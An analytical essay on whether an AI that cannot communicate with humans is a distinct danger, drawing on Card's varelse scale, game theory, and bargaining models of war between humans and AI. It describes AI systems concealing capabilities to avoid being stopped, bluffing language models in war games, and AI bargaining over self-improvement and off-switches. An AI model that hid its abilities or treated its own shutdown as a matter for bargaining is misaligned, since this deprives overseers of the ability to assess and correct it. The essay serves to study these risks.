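# Is an AI that cannot communicate with humans a different kind of danger from one that can?

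## Card's scale of foreignness and what "cannot communicate" can mean

In the novels of the American science-fiction writer Orson Scott Card, a *varelse* is a living thing with which no conversation is possible, so nobody can know its purposes. Card introduced the word in *Speaker for the Dead* (1986), the sequel to *Ender's Game*, and his characters spend much of the series arguing over which creatures are varelse and whether humans can do anything but fight them. Artificial intelligence (AI) raises the same question outside fiction. Some AI systems talk fluently, but others, real or imagined, may never produce anything a human could interpret. Whether a silent AI would be more dangerous than a talkative one, dangerous in some other way, or neither depends a good deal on what "cannot communicate" means, and people use the phrase for several different things.

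Most AI systems that talk today are language models. A language model is a neural network (a very large calculation with adjustable settings) that engineers train on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. When a user types a question, the program splits the text into short pieces, turns each piece into a list of numbers and passes the lists through many layers of arithmetic. The last layer produces a probability for every possible next piece. The program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. The numbers computed along the way are called *activations*. Users see only the text. Researchers can record every activation, but the numbers have no labels. Interpretability research tries to explain in human terms what a network computes internally, and it has so far explained only part of these activations. A language model can therefore write fluently while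 much of its computation remains unexplained.

A *misaligned* AI is one whose goals conflict with those of the people it affects, whether or not it can talk to them. An AI could share every human goal but be unable to express any of them, and one that chats pleasantly with its users could be working towards something they would hate.

### Four kinds of stranger, and a beast

In the novels, Valentine Wiggin, sister of the hero, Ender, devises the scale and publishes it under the pen name Demosthenes. It classifies strangers by how foreign they are to the person classifying them. An *utlänning* is a human from another city or country of one's own world. A *främling* is a human from another world, as Ender is to the colonists of the planet Lusitania. A *raman* (plural *ramen*) belongs to another species, but people can reach an understanding with it and therefore count it as a person. The pequeninos,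 small forest-dwellers native to Lusitania, end up in this class. *Varelse* are the true aliens, and they include all the animals. Valentine writes of them, "They live, but we cannot guess what purposes or causes make them act." They may be intelligent or even self-aware, but humans have no way to find out.

Three of the names are everyday Swedish words for "foreigner", "stranger" and "creature". *Raman* is not, and the Ender's Game Wiki, a fan site, offers only a guess that it combines "coarse" and "man". The site also records a fifth word, *djur*, which Ender uses once for something worse than a varelse, "the dire beast, that comes in the night with slavering jaws". The fans infer that a djur lacks reason and self-awareness, though one line is thin evidence for that. If all animals are varelse, then most varelse are harmless, since people live among sparrows and cattle without talking to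 them or fighting them. Card needed another word for the creature that attacks. His vocabulary therefore separates being impossible to communicate with from being dangerous, and anyone who thinks the first leads to the second has to argue for it.

Patrick Thaddeus Jackson, a scholar of international relations, thinks the scale has three steps, not four. In *Communities and otherness* (2012), a post on the blog Duck of Minerva, he points out that utlänning and främling differ only in how far away the stranger lives, since both already share the category "human" with the speaker. Raman and varelse differ in whether the parties recognize each other as somebody to deal with. This seems right, and it means that the lower half of the scale has little bearing on AI, since no AI is a human from far away. For AI, the important distinction is between raman and varelse.

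The novels don't settle where that line runs or who draws it. In another passage from Valentine, the epigraph to the first chapter, which the publisher Macmillan reprints, the difference is "not in the creature judged, but in the creature judging", although the definition makes varelse sound like a fact about the creature. Valentine adds that when humans declare a species raman, they show that they themselves have reached moral maturity, whether or not the species has. The history of the Formics fits this. Humans took that insect-like species for varelse and all but exterminated it in a war, then came to call it raman after Ender published its side of the story, though the Formics had not changed.

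A character in *Xenocide* (1991), the third novel, is more cynical and calls varelse just a word for "Intelligence-that-we've-decided-to-kill". The plot gives this view some support. In a classroom scene recounted in Shmoop's *Speaker for the Dead Chapter 2 Summary*, a student named Plikt explains the scale and immediately uses it to excuse Ender. Plikt argues that Ender did no wrong in destroying the Formics because he believed they were varelse, though another student is sceptical. The literary scholar Carl Malmgren takes a middle position in *Self and Other in SF* (1993), arguing that the label depends on where the judge stands and not on the creature's essence.

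The relational reading is the most useful of these. Whether something is unreadable, like whether it is foreign, depends on the reader, and also on the reader's tools. An AI could pass from varelse to raman because somebody invented a better instrument, even if the AI itself stayed the same. Valentine's version goes too far if it means that a generous judge is always correct. A judge can credit a creature with purposes it does not have, and a machine trained on human text gives judges many chances to make this mistake because it produces friendly sentences by design.

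### Two deaths on Lusitania

The pequeninos easily pass Card's test. At the start of the novel, one of them, Rooter, talks with Pipo, a xenologer, or scientist who studies aliens. Rooter speaks both Portuguese and Stark, the common language of the human worlds. He plays with words, picks up "acrobat" on first hearing and asks whether some humans do that for a living. Some years later the pequeninos kill Pipo by cutting him open, and later they kill his son and successor, Libo, the same way.

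The pequeninos meant it as an honour. When a pequenino dies in this ritual, it grows into a tree and lives on in what the species calls the third life. They wanted to give the same to two humans they respected, and did not know that humans have no third life. They are horrified when Ender explains this.

So both deaths came from ignorance of one fact of biology, which either language could have expressed in a sentence, and not from hostility or any conflict of goals in the ordinary sense. Presumably nobody mentioned this fact because each side took its own way of dying for granted. Starways Congress, the government of the human worlds, had also forbidden Pipo to ask the pequeninos direct questions or tell them anything about human society, to protect them from human influence. After Pipo's death Congress tightened the rules, which made the misunderstanding harder to clear up, and scholars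 who had taken the pequeninos for ramen began to wonder whether they were varelse. As Malmgren describes it, Ender learned the truth by asking plain questions and taking the answers at face value.

The story doesn't prove anything against talking, because the law had severely limited the conversation from the start, and more talk solved the problem on Lusitania. But it does show that exchanging sentences with a creature is different from knowing what it will do and why, a distinction Card's definition doesn't make. Pipo had talked with the aliens for years, and he died because he didn't know what they would do or why.

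The example applies to AI only in part. Malmgren complains that communication in these novels presupposes a sense of fairness, personal responsibility and the capacity for guilt, and that the pequeninos "talk like hard-headed midwesterners". A single honest conversation could settle the matter because the two species were so alike, and there is no guarantee that an AI would be that similar to humans.

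### Five things the phrase can mean

Communication here means passing information by signals that the receiver can interpret, whether or not the receiver believes them. Somebody might say that an AI "cannot communicate" in at least five situations, and these need different fixes.

The simplest meaning of "cannot communicate" is that there is *no channel*. No signal gets from one party to the other, as when a program runs on a sealed machine with no screen or network connection. The AI might be able to speak English, but someone would have to connect a cable before it could communicate.

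Communication can also fail because signals arrive but there is *no shared code*. In Stanisław Lem's novel *His Master's Voice*, scientists receive a message from the stars as a stream of neutrinos, particles that pass through almost everything. The channel works, but they cannot read the message. In the narrator's comparison, they analyse the "ink" and learn nothing about the writer. They need to decipher the message, and whether a capable mind could always do so is a hard question.

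People easily confuse this case with that of *no shared concepts*, where a dictionary would not be enough because one party has no idea that corresponds to the other's word. Malmgren mentions aliens in a story by Terry Carr who insist that two and two are orange. Every word is familiar, but the sentence is still useless. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever bring the problem to AI in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (2024). Their example is Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which uses human concepts to say that no robot may injure a human or let one come to harm. If an AI's concepts are alien, it cannot hold the law's content, and Cappelen and Dever conclude that one has to settle whether AI has alien concepts before one can even think about aligning it. They don't regard the case as hopeless, however. The task becomes finding which of the AI's own concepts are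 suitably related to harm and injury. That may be less exotic than it sounds, since a guide dog presumably lacks the human concept of a traffic injury but still keeps its owner off the road.

Another case is *speech that nobody can believe*. It counts as communication by the definition above, since the receiver interprets the signal correctly, but it may be useless. Suppose an observer thinks it 70 per cent likely that an AI is peaceful, and the AI promises not to attack. If a peaceful AI would certainly make that promise, and a hostile AI would certainly make it too, to gain time, then the observer learns nothing from it and the figure stays at 70 per cent. If a hostile AI would make the promise only half the time, the figure rises to 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5), or about 82 per cent. The less often a hostile AI would make the promise, the more the observer learns from hearing it. Game theorists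 call messages *cheap talk* when they take no effort or resources to send and bind nobody. The usual remedy is to add something more than words, such as an inspection, a deposit or a record of kept promises. A promise becomes *credible* when the other party has good reason to believe that the speaker will keep it. A small example of the problem occurs on Lusitania, where a pequenino called Human complains that humans are stupid because they refuse to believe what the pequeninos tell them.

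Last, a party may be *unwilling to speak*. Pipo has a channel, a common language and a willing listener, but he stays silent because the law requires it. "You never tell us anything," Rooter says. A misaligned AI might keep quiet about its aims because humans who knew them would switch it off. Better translation would not help in either case. One has to change what the silent party stands to gain or lose by speaking, or find out without its help.

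These conditions can look alike from outside. Someone who receives no message from an AI can't tell whether it has no channel, shares no code with the listener or doesn't want to talk. Several conditions can also occur together. In the events that led to Pipo's death, only the channel was working. There was a legal silence, Pipo had a poor command of the pequeninos' language, their idea of death had no human counterpart, and they complained of not being believed.

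### Who fails to understand whom

Incomprehension can be *mutual*, where neither party can interpret the other, or *one-sided*, where only one party is unable to. On Lusitania, the humans understand less than the pequeninos do. Pipo asks Rooter why, if the pequeninos learn so little from their visitors, they speak two human languages while he is still struggling with theirs. The xenologers are so aware of this gap that they discuss nothing until they are back behind their own gate.

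Whether incomprehension is one-sided or mutual matters because a party that understands its opponent without being understood can predict, flatter and deceive it. If neither understands the other, neither has that advantage, though they may still come into conflict by accident. A language model resembles the one-sided case because it has learned from a vast amount of human writing and can process almost anything a person types, while its activations remain hard for people to interpret. An AI trained on something other than human text, such as the control signals of a power grid, could be closer to the mutual case.

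Conversely, if interpretability worked well enough, people could learn an AI's purposes from its activations even if it never communicated with them. Card's definition of varelse excludes this possibility, because it implies that a being's purposes can't be known without conversation. An AI could also be able to talk without being open to inspection.

### Three readings of "a distinct kind of risk"

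The phrase "a different kind of danger" is just as vague. Someone who says that an AI that cannot communicate poses a different kind of danger could be making any of three claims. A fair comparison is between two AI systems with the same goals and abilities, only one of which can communicate with humans.

The claim may be about *likelihood*, meaning that an AI that cannot communicate is more likely to do harm. It may be about *mechanism*, meaning that the harm comes about in a different way, as it did on Lusitania, where two men died from what was meant as a gift. Or it may be about *remedy*, meaning that people need different precautions. Any one of these can be true without the others. A household may run a smaller risk from carbon monoxide than from a kitchen fire and still need a detector, because the gas has no smell. In the same way, an AI that never speaks might be no more likely to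 do harm than one that does, and questioning, negotiation and warnings might still be useless as precautions against it. Conversely, a broken telephone line between two armies could make a war more likely without changing what the war is about.

People make such claims in public. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used a group of language models to extract guests' arguments about AI risk from 491 episodes of Lex Fridman's interview podcast, and to sort the arguments about human extinction by the causal story behind them. One pessimistic story, "Alien AI minds evade human understanding", begins with a superintelligent AI whose thinking is beyond human imagination. Humans then fail to recognise it, predict it or communicate with it, which allows it to dominate or harm them. The researchers found five chains of reasoning of this type, from four speakers.

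That makes it a minority argument. The pessimistic catalogue contains 115 chains, and its most common story, with 14 chains from 12 speakers, is that a misaligned superintelligence removes humanity because its goals have no place for humans. That story does not involve incomprehension. In another story, with six chains, humans cannot negotiate with a far more capable AI, but the obstacle is the gap in intelligence and power. One podcast is a narrow sample, and language models worded the titles and summaries, so the counts show little more than that the argument is in circulation. As summarised, the argument is also mainly about how an AI could do harm. Blindness "allows" the AI to do harm, but explaining why it would do so requires another premise, such as misalignment.

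### Two games

Arguments about whether silence is dangerous often rely on two small models from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what someone else chooses. In both models, two players, A and B, choose at the same time. Each cell gives A's payoff first, then B's, and higher numbers are better.

In the *prisoner's dilemma*, the police hold two suspects in separate cells, and each can stay silent (cooperate) or inform on the other (defect).

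| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. A therefore does better by defecting whatever B does, and the same holds for B, so two players who care only about these payoffs end up with 1 each when they could have had 3. The suspects' inability to communicate from separate cells does not cause this outcome, because the payoffs would be the same if they sat in one room and swore loyalty to each other.

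The *stag hunt* has a different structure. Two hunters can bring down a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone.

| | B hunts stag | B hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| A hunts stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A hunts hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Here A wants to do whatever B does. If B hunts the stag, so should A, and neither then has a reason to desert. But a hunter who waits for the stag alone goes hungry. If A thinks the probability that B will hunt the stag is *p*, hunting the stag is worth 4*p* to A on average. The hare is worth 3 for certain, so A should join the hunt only if *p* is above three quarters. Two hunters who would both prefer the stag can each settle for a hare because they doubt that the other will hunt the stag.

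In the stag hunt, if B says "stag" and A finds it believable enough to raise *p* from one half to nine tenths, A's best choice changes and both are better off. In the prisoner's dilemma, no value of *p* makes cooperation A's best choice, so talk can help only if it introduces something not in the table, such as a penalty for breaking one's word or the prospect of meeting again. How much humans would lose by facing an AI that cannot communicate therefore depends in part on which game is closer to their situation.

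## The view that incomprehension makes war more likely

In most real disputes, the two sides can divide what they want, which the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt don't allow. Two armies that claim the same valley, for example, can draw a line across it. When such a deal is possible, war is hard to explain, because it brings death and destruction to both sides, and they could have agreed on a line without fighting. The political scientist James Fearon (1995) built a model around this puzzle in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, and the philosopher Simon Goldstein (2025) applied it to AI in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*. Goldstein concludes that the usual causes of peace may well be missing between humans and AI systems, and much of his argument depends on how badly the two would understand each other.

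### The bargaining range

Suppose A and B dispute resources worth 1 in total. If they fight, the winner takes whatever survives. Let *p* be A's chance of winning and *d* the share of the resources that the war destroys. On average, A gets *p*(1 − *d*) from fighting and B gets (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*).

If the odds are even and war destroys a fifth of everything, *p* is 0.5 and *d* is 0.2, so war is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to each side. Each side therefore prefers any deal that gives it more than 0.4. B gets more than 0.4 whenever A gets less than 0.6, so any split that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6 is better for both than fighting. These splits make up the *bargaining range*.

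In general the range runs from *p*(1 − *d*) to *p*(1 − *d*) + *d*. (Goldstein's paper mistakenly gives the upper end as (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*), which is B's payoff from war. The political scientist Robert Powell gives the correct value in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006).) The width is always *d*, whatever the odds. If A's chance of winning is 0.9, the range runs from 0.72 to 0.92, and B gets a poor deal but still a better one than war. So neither weakness nor opposed goals are enough to cause a war.

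Fearon assumes that the parties can divide the stake finely and have no taste for gambling, but these assumptions matter less than one might expect. Powell points out that two sides that cannot divide the prize could draw lots for it, with the same odds as the war would give them, and avoid the destruction. In principle, there is always an agreement that both sides prefer to fighting. Fearon argues that the parties fail to find or keep such an agreement mainly because they lack information about each other or cannot trust each other's promises.

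### When both sides expect to win

Everything so far assumes that A and B agree on *p*. Suppose instead that each puts its own chance of winning at 0.7. They cannot both be right, but each now values war at 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 and will refuse anything less. The two demands add up to 1.12, but there is only 1 to share, so no bargain is acceptable to both. Any shared estimate of *p*, even a wrong one, would have left room for a bargain.

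It is easy to work out how far apart the estimates have to be. Say A puts A's chance at *a*, while B puts A's chance at *b*. A demands *a*(1 − *d*) and B demands (1 − *b*)(1 − *d*). Together the demands exceed 1 when

(1 − *d*)(1 + *a* − *b*) > 1, which is the same as *a* − *b* > *d*/(1 − *d*).

When *d* is 0.2, the right-hand side is 0.25. In the example, A puts its own chance of winning at 0.7 and B puts A's chance at 0.3. The gap of 0.4 is larger than 0.25, so there is no deal. If each side had put its own chance at 0.6, the gap would have been 0.2 and their demands would have totalled 0.96, leaving 0.04 to bargain over.

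| Share destroyed (*d*) | Gap between the estimates that rules out a deal |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | more than 0.05 |
| 0.1 | more than 0.11 |
| 0.2 | more than 0.25 |
| 0.3 | more than 0.43 |
| 0.5 | no gap is large enough |

Disagreement about the odds of winning makes war more likely only when the sides are too optimistic. If both underrate their chances, they demand less, and the range of deals they would both accept widens. Disagreement is most dangerous when the sides expect to lose little by fighting. Goldstein thinks a conflict with AI systems might be largely digital, a struggle over information and parts of the internet. If that left most of the prize intact, a small disagreement about the odds would be enough to rule out a deal.

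### Why humans and AI systems might disagree

Goldstein's argument covers AI systems that have goals in conflict with those of humans, can reason strategically by predicting others' decisions and planning around them, and have roughly human-level power. It excludes very unequal contests because a much weaker AI would pose little threat and a much stronger one might have no reason to bargain. Goldstein counts any large, sustained and violent conflict over some goal as war, including a guerrilla campaign by loosely coordinated AI systems without a state or an army.

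This model requires an AI that reasons strategically. To predict human decisions, such an AI must understand humans fairly well, whether or not it can say anything to them. The incomprehension is therefore mostly on the human side. The model would not describe an AI that had learned only from the signals of a power grid and understood nothing about people, though such an AI might do great damage.

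Goldstein lists seven reasons why *p* would be hard to estimate in such a war:

- Developers measure AI abilities with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, and there is no obvious way to turn a score on a multiple-choice exam into a chance of victory.
- The fighting may take unfamiliar forms, with little history to learn from.
- Weapons may work on one side only, since a biological weapon does nothing to a computer.
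- Humans and AI systems have never fought a war, whereas rival states have often fought before, sometimes over the same ground.
- AI systems are hard to interpret, so people have little insight into how one would go about winning.
- An AI may behave unexpectedly in conditions unlike those of its training.
- It may also make decisions far faster than people can.

These are good reasons to expect both sides to be uncertain, but they can be uncertain without disagreeing. If neither knows who would win and both put the probability at 0.5, the range does not narrow. Goldstein anticipates this objection and gives three reasons why the two estimates would also differ.

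One reason incomprehension might make war more likely is that humans and AI systems may weigh the same evidence differently. Fearon considered this possibility for states. He argued that, on a strict definition of rationality, two rational parties with the same information must agree on each side's odds of winning, so a lasting disagreement means that someone has secret information or is reasoning imperfectly about a complicated world. He suspected that imperfect reasoning might matter more often than secret information about military strength. Leaders should lower their own odds when an opponent refuses to back down, since the refusal suggests hidden strength, but he knew of no clear case in the diplomatic record where they had. If human governments reason this badly about each other, it is easy to believe that humans and an AI would do worse. How much worse presumably depends on the AI.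 A language model has learned from human writing and may have picked up human ways of assessing a war, including the mistakes, so this part of the argument is more convincing for systems trained on something else.

Goldstein also expects humans to be overconfident. People who think of AI systems as docile tools may not realise they have anyone to bargain with, and will in effect put their own chance of winning at 1. With *d* at 0.2 they would then demand 0.8, and an AI that put its own chance of winning above one in four would have to refuse. The ability to speak might help most here, because a demand in plain English is hard to mistake for a software fault. Coming to see the AI as a party one has to deal with, rather than a tool, is much like the shift from varelse to raman. Speech might still not be enough, because people have heard chatbots make all kinds of demands and could easily dismiss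 another.

The last of the three reasons is bluffing, and it limits what conversation can do about all the others.

### What asking would achieve

Humans who don't know how strong an AI is could ask it, but the following example shows why the answer might be worthless. Suppose that an AI is equally likely to be strong, with a 0.7 chance of winning a war, or weak, with a 0.3 chance. Only the AI knows which it is. War would again destroy a fifth of the resources. The humans make a single offer, and the AI either accepts it or goes to war.

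A strong AI will accept nothing below 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, while a weak one will accept 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. If the humans offer 0.56, they are sure of peace and keep 0.44. If they offer 0.24, a weak AI accepts and they keep 0.76, while a strong AI fights and leaves them with an expected 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. The low offer therefore gives them 0.50 on average, which is better than 0.44, so humans who reason correctly will make it and accept an even chance of war.

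If the AI could speak first and the humans believed whatever it told them, a strong AI would say "strong" and get 0.56. But a weak AI would say the same, to get 0.56 instead of 0.24. The claim is cheap talk, meaning that making it does not directly change either side's payoff, so the humans go back to offering 0.24, and the chance of war is still one half. Fearon proves a general version of this for a model in which one state makes a demand and the other accepts or fights. When the talk is cheap, as long as the side making the demand does not choose it at random, it makes the same demand whatever it hears, and the risk of war is the same as it would be without talk.

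This result means that, as far as disagreement about strength goes, an AI that can only make statements that humans cannot check and that it loses nothing by making is no safer than one that cannot communicate at all. Fearon makes exceptions for reputations built over repeated dealings and for costly signals, which require the sender to risk or give up something. States send costly signals by mobilising troops, signing alliances or making public threats that would embarrass them at home if they backed down. But such a signal works only if a weaker party would hesitate to send it, and the reason to hesitate is often that it might start a war. An AI could prove its strength very convincingly by breaking into a military network, but the humans might well respond by attacking it.

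The historical cases are sobering because the parties had embassies, interpreters and plenty of time. On 21 July 1914, the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats or military measures against Serbia. The warning was true but had little effect. Three days earlier, the German secretary of state had written to his ambassador in London that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". The Germans understood the warning, but they knew that Russia would have said the same thing if it had been bluffing.

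Before their war of 1904, Japan and Russia disagreed about their relative strength. The Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty, provided that Japan attacked immediately. On the formula above, a gap of about 0.5 rules out a deal unless the war would destroy at least a third of what is at stake. Japan had much better intelligence than Russia and knew how far its own army had improved, and Fearon reports that most historians think Japan would have compromised. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts about the army's quality, and explaining the plan of attack would have spoiled it. An AI could face the same difficulty if its strength lay in knowing of a flaw in somebody's security system. It could prove this only by revealing the flaw, which the owners would then repair.

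Some evidence suggests that present AI systems bluff when a situation rewards it. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises totalling 329 turns. On each turn a model announced an intention to its opponent and separately chose an action, which did not have to match. The models announced intentions they did not follow, without being instructed to deceive. Threats provoked escalation more often than compliance, and the conflict sped up when both sides had a record of meaning what they said. None of the models ever chose to give way, though they sometimes reduced the level of violence. These results show that conflicts can escalate even when the opponents share a language and have a habit of keeping their word. They do not show how an AI would treat humans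 in a real dispute, because this was a war game between AI systems in which every match ended with a winner.

An AI can also hide its strength without using language. Aydin Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, models an AI that humans would stop if they knew how capable it was. If highly capable AI systems are not too common and the burden of hiding is small compared with the benefit of being left running, every highly capable AI in the model conceals its ability, including those that share human goals. Humans then cannot learn anything about capability from tests, and catching an AI concealing its ability does not show that it is misaligned. This concealment can eliminate the bargaining range. If an AI has a 0.6 chance of winning but has led humans to believe the chance is 0.3, the gap is 0.3, and with a fifth of the resources at risk, no deal is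 acceptable to both sides.

More ordinary communication would therefore remove only some of the disagreement. Through it, humans can learn that there is a party to bargain with, and the two sides can compare their reasoning, which would help if they were honestly weighing the same facts in different ways. When one side gains by misreporting hidden facts, humans need evidence they can check for themselves. For this problem, Goldstein suggests better tests of the abilities that would matter in a war, more interpretability research, and war games, all of which could be done with an AI that cannot communicate.

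### Power that is about to shift

Parties can also fight when nobody is mistaken or lying. Goldstein expects AI systems to keep gaining strength because their performance improves predictably as developers add data and computing power, some abilities appear suddenly, and AI systems that help to improve AI could speed up the process. Suppose an AI has a 0.3 chance of winning a war today, everybody knows its chance will rise to 0.6 next year and then stay there, and war destroys a fifth of the resources.

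If the humans fight now, they can expect 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. If they wait, the AI will be able to insist on 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, because it could get that much by fighting, and the humans will have at most 0.52 from then on. Humans who care mainly about the long run will prefer to attack now. If the AI's chance were going to rise only to 0.5, it could insist on no more than 0.40, the humans would keep 0.60, and waiting would be better. Powell shows more generally that when the parties are patient, war follows if the rise in *p* is greater than *d*/(1 − *d*). With *d* at 0.2, this threshold is 0.25, the same as for disagreement.

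A permanent split of 0.35 for the AI and 0.65 for the humans would be better for both than war now, which is worth 0.24 to the AI and 0.56 to the humans. But both sides know that the AI could get 0.48 next year by threatening to fight, so its promise to stay at 0.35 is not credible. This is a *commitment problem*, in which both sides would gain from a deal but cannot trust each other to keep it. Fearon's point is that a declining power, here the humans, fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it expects no attack.

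Perfect communication would not change any of these numbers. The AI could make its promise in flawless English, and the humans could even read its plans from its activations, but they would find that it intends to ask for more once it can get more. In Powell's model the parties fight because they understand the situation, and this is the main weakness in the idea that war between humans and AI would come from a failure to understand each other.

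Powell goes further and argues that learning more about an opponent can bring war closer. His example is Britain in the 1930s. At first the British government did not know how much Hitler wanted, and it made repeated concessions, hoping to satisfy him. After Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia in March 1939, Britain became increasingly sure that no concession it could live with would be enough. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he could not see "any way of accommodating him". Powell concedes that nobody can know for certain what two fully informed governments would have done. Still, the case suggests that translating an AI might not make it less frightening, because the translation might reveal demands that humans were unwilling to meet.

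Better understanding can help with the problem of shifting power in one case, when the rising party would not use its new strength against the other. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adapts Fearon's and Powell's models to two states, one of which is about to gain a decisive advantage from powerful AI. That state knows whether it would abuse the advantage, but its rival does not, so the rival may attack out of fear even if the state would have left it alone. Ignorance is again part of the problem here. If the rising party were an AI, and people could establish from its activations that its goals were harmless, they would have less reason to fight it. They would also need to know that those goals would survive the changes that made it stronger, which nothing the AI said about itself today would settle.

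Otherwise, the remedy has to be a way to make promises binding. Mohseni describes a milder version of the same problem, in which humans can halt the development of a more powerful AI instead of going to war. They halt it whenever they expect the later bargain to leave them worse off than the present one, even if some later division would have been better for both sides. If the AI could commit to such a division in advance, this loss would disappear. Mohseni is cautious about whether it could, because the AI may later be able to outwit whoever enforces the commitment, and recommends setting up an arrangement while humans still have leverage. A 2026 forum post, *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, suggests that advanced AI systems might be capable of credible commitments that humans cannot make. But it is mainly about AI systems bargaining with each other, and humans would benefit only if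 they could verify the commitments too.

Sometimes the thing in dispute is also a source of power. Goldstein's examples are an AI's freedom to improve itself and humans' ability to switch it off. Goldstein argues that no obvious compromise over self-improvement is possible, since even limited permission shifts some power. This seems too strong. Powell discusses a later model of Fearon's in which two states bargain over land that makes its owner militarily stronger. As long as each small piece of land changes the odds of winning a war only slightly, the states never fight. One side cedes land a little at a time and never reaches a point where it would prefer war to the next concession.

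Bargaining can break down when a single concession makes the odds of winning a war jump, as the loss of a mountain pass might. If the dissatisfied side makes the offers, a jump of any size can cause war. If the other side makes them, the jump must be at least *d*/(1 − *d*). By this reasoning, humans and an AI could bargain over self-improvement in small steps if ability grew smoothly with each step, though the humans might concede a little more every year. Abilities that appear suddenly would disrupt this bargaining. An off-switch is even harder to bargain over, because it either works or it doesn't, and agreeing to one could take an AI from a fair chance of winning to almost none.

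To deal with shifting power, Goldstein proposes limiting how fast AI abilities grow and stopping AI systems from improving other AI systems. European diplomacy offers a loose precedent. Fearon notes that states that gained territory sometimes allowed their rivals compensating gains, which made a preventive attack less tempting. A limit on growth would work the same way whether or not the AI talked. Slower growth alone might not be enough for humans who look far ahead, because small rises in *p* add up, and two rises of 0.2 eventually leave humans as badly off as a single rise of 0.4. But if the limit kept the total rise that humans could expect below *d*/(1 − *d*), shifting power would give patient humans no reason to attack, whatever the AI promised. Goldstein's third cause of war, a lack of natural stopping points that both sides would recognise, mostly affects how far a war spreads once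 it has begun.

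## The view that a mind nobody can read invites a first strike

Two parties that want nothing from each other can still go to war if each fears that the other will attack first. Some people think a mind that nobody can read is dangerous for this reason. Nobody can rule out that it is about to attack, and waiting would let it strike first, so the safest course is to attack it first. If the mind cannot read its opponents either, it has the same reason to attack them.

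### The Formics and the virus

In *Ender's Game* (1985), humans have fought off two Formic invasions and are preparing for a third. The Formics communicate by thought alone, and Ender's superior, Colonel Graff, thinks they probably cannot tell that humans are thinking beings. In a conversation reprinted by SparkNotes, Ender concludes that the whole war is "because we can't talk to each other". Graff replies that when the other side can't tell its story, "you can never be sure he isn't trying to kill you". Ender asks what would happen if humans left the Formics alone, and Graff points out that the Formics came first. The humans send a fleet, and Ender destroys the Formics' home planet, believing he is playing a simulation.

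Afterwards Ender finds the egg of a surviving queen, who can reach his mind directly. She explains that the Formics had not recognised humans as intelligent, because humans have no collective mind, and that they realised their mistake too late. Graff's fear was reasonable, since the Formics had invaded twice. But they had no way to tell humans that they now knew better.

In the novel *Xenocide*, the descolada is a virus that the pequeninos need in order to pass into their third life, but it is deadly to all other life. According to EBSCO, a reference publisher, Starways Congress sends a fleet to destroy the planet Lusitania so that the virus can never spread, which would also kill the humans and pequeninos who live there. On Lusitania, the biologists Novinha and Ela look for a way to make the virus harmless. According to SuperSummary, Ela's sister Quara objects that the virus is sentient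 and that nobody may destroy or even modify it. Their brother Grego rejects her claim that it is intelligent and can communicate.

Humans know that the descolada kills without having to communicate with it, but they don't know whether destroying it would mean killing somebody. In the Formics' case, the lack of communication kept humans from learning that the Formics had changed their minds, whereas with the descolada they can't tell whether it has a mind at all.

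In a passage from *Xenocide* that opens the philosophical essay *Amazona vittata*, Card's characters set two conditions for killing another species. The species "seems bent on destroying us", and communication with it is impossible. Against such a species, they say, "we are justified in any action necessary to save ourselves". The Chinese novelist Liu Cixin gave a more radical argument that does not require apparent hostility.

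### The chain of suspicion

In Liu's *The Dark Forest* (2008), a sociologist named Luo Ji works out why the universe seems empty. Zhang (2024), in *The ‘Three-Body Problem’, the Imperative of Survival*, sets out the reasoning, which goes roughly like this:

1. Every civilisation needs above all to survive.
2. Civilisations keep growing, but the amount of matter in the universe stays the same, so they are potential rivals.
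3. Civilisation A cannot tell whether civilisation B is benevolent or malicious.
4. A also cannot tell whether B thinks A is benevolent. Even a benevolent B might attack out of fear.
5. Nor can A tell what B thinks A thinks of B, and so on without end. Luo Ji calls this the chain of suspicion.
6. Differences in power between civilisations are likely to be huge and unpredictable, and technology can advance in sudden leaps, so B may not stay weak for long.

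Luo Ji concludes that every civilisation is like an armed hunter in a dark forest, who has to keep quiet and shoot anything that gives itself away.

The chain can form even between people who share a language. Later in the novel, five human warships escape into deep space, each with some 2,000 people aboard. Their commanders come from the same planet and could presumably talk to each other. They still conclude that they must attack to improve their chances of survival, and one ship is hit seconds before its own commander would have fired. The crews cannot trust what the others say, and being unable to speak at all would only have made that worse.

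The economist Thomas Schelling studied the same fear during the Cold War. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), he examined the idea that a small initial probability of attack grows through a "multiplier" effect, as each side fears what the other fears. He asked whether two rational players who fully understood their predicament could still be its victims, and the answer depends on the numbers.

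### How much fear is enough

Suppose a party that strikes first survives with probability *s*. If it waits, the other side attacks with probability *q*, and the attack is always fatal, so the waiting party survives with probability 1 − *q*. Striking first is better when *s* > 1 − *q*, or equivalently when *q* > 1 − *s*.

If *s* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.1, waiting gives a 0.9 chance of survival, which is better than the 0.8 from striking. If *q* is 0.3, waiting gives 0.7, so striking is better. The two options are equal when *q* is 0.2, so believing that the chance of being attacked is just over 20 per cent is enough to justify striking first. If first strikes worked 95 per cent of the time, that threshold would fall to 5 per cent.

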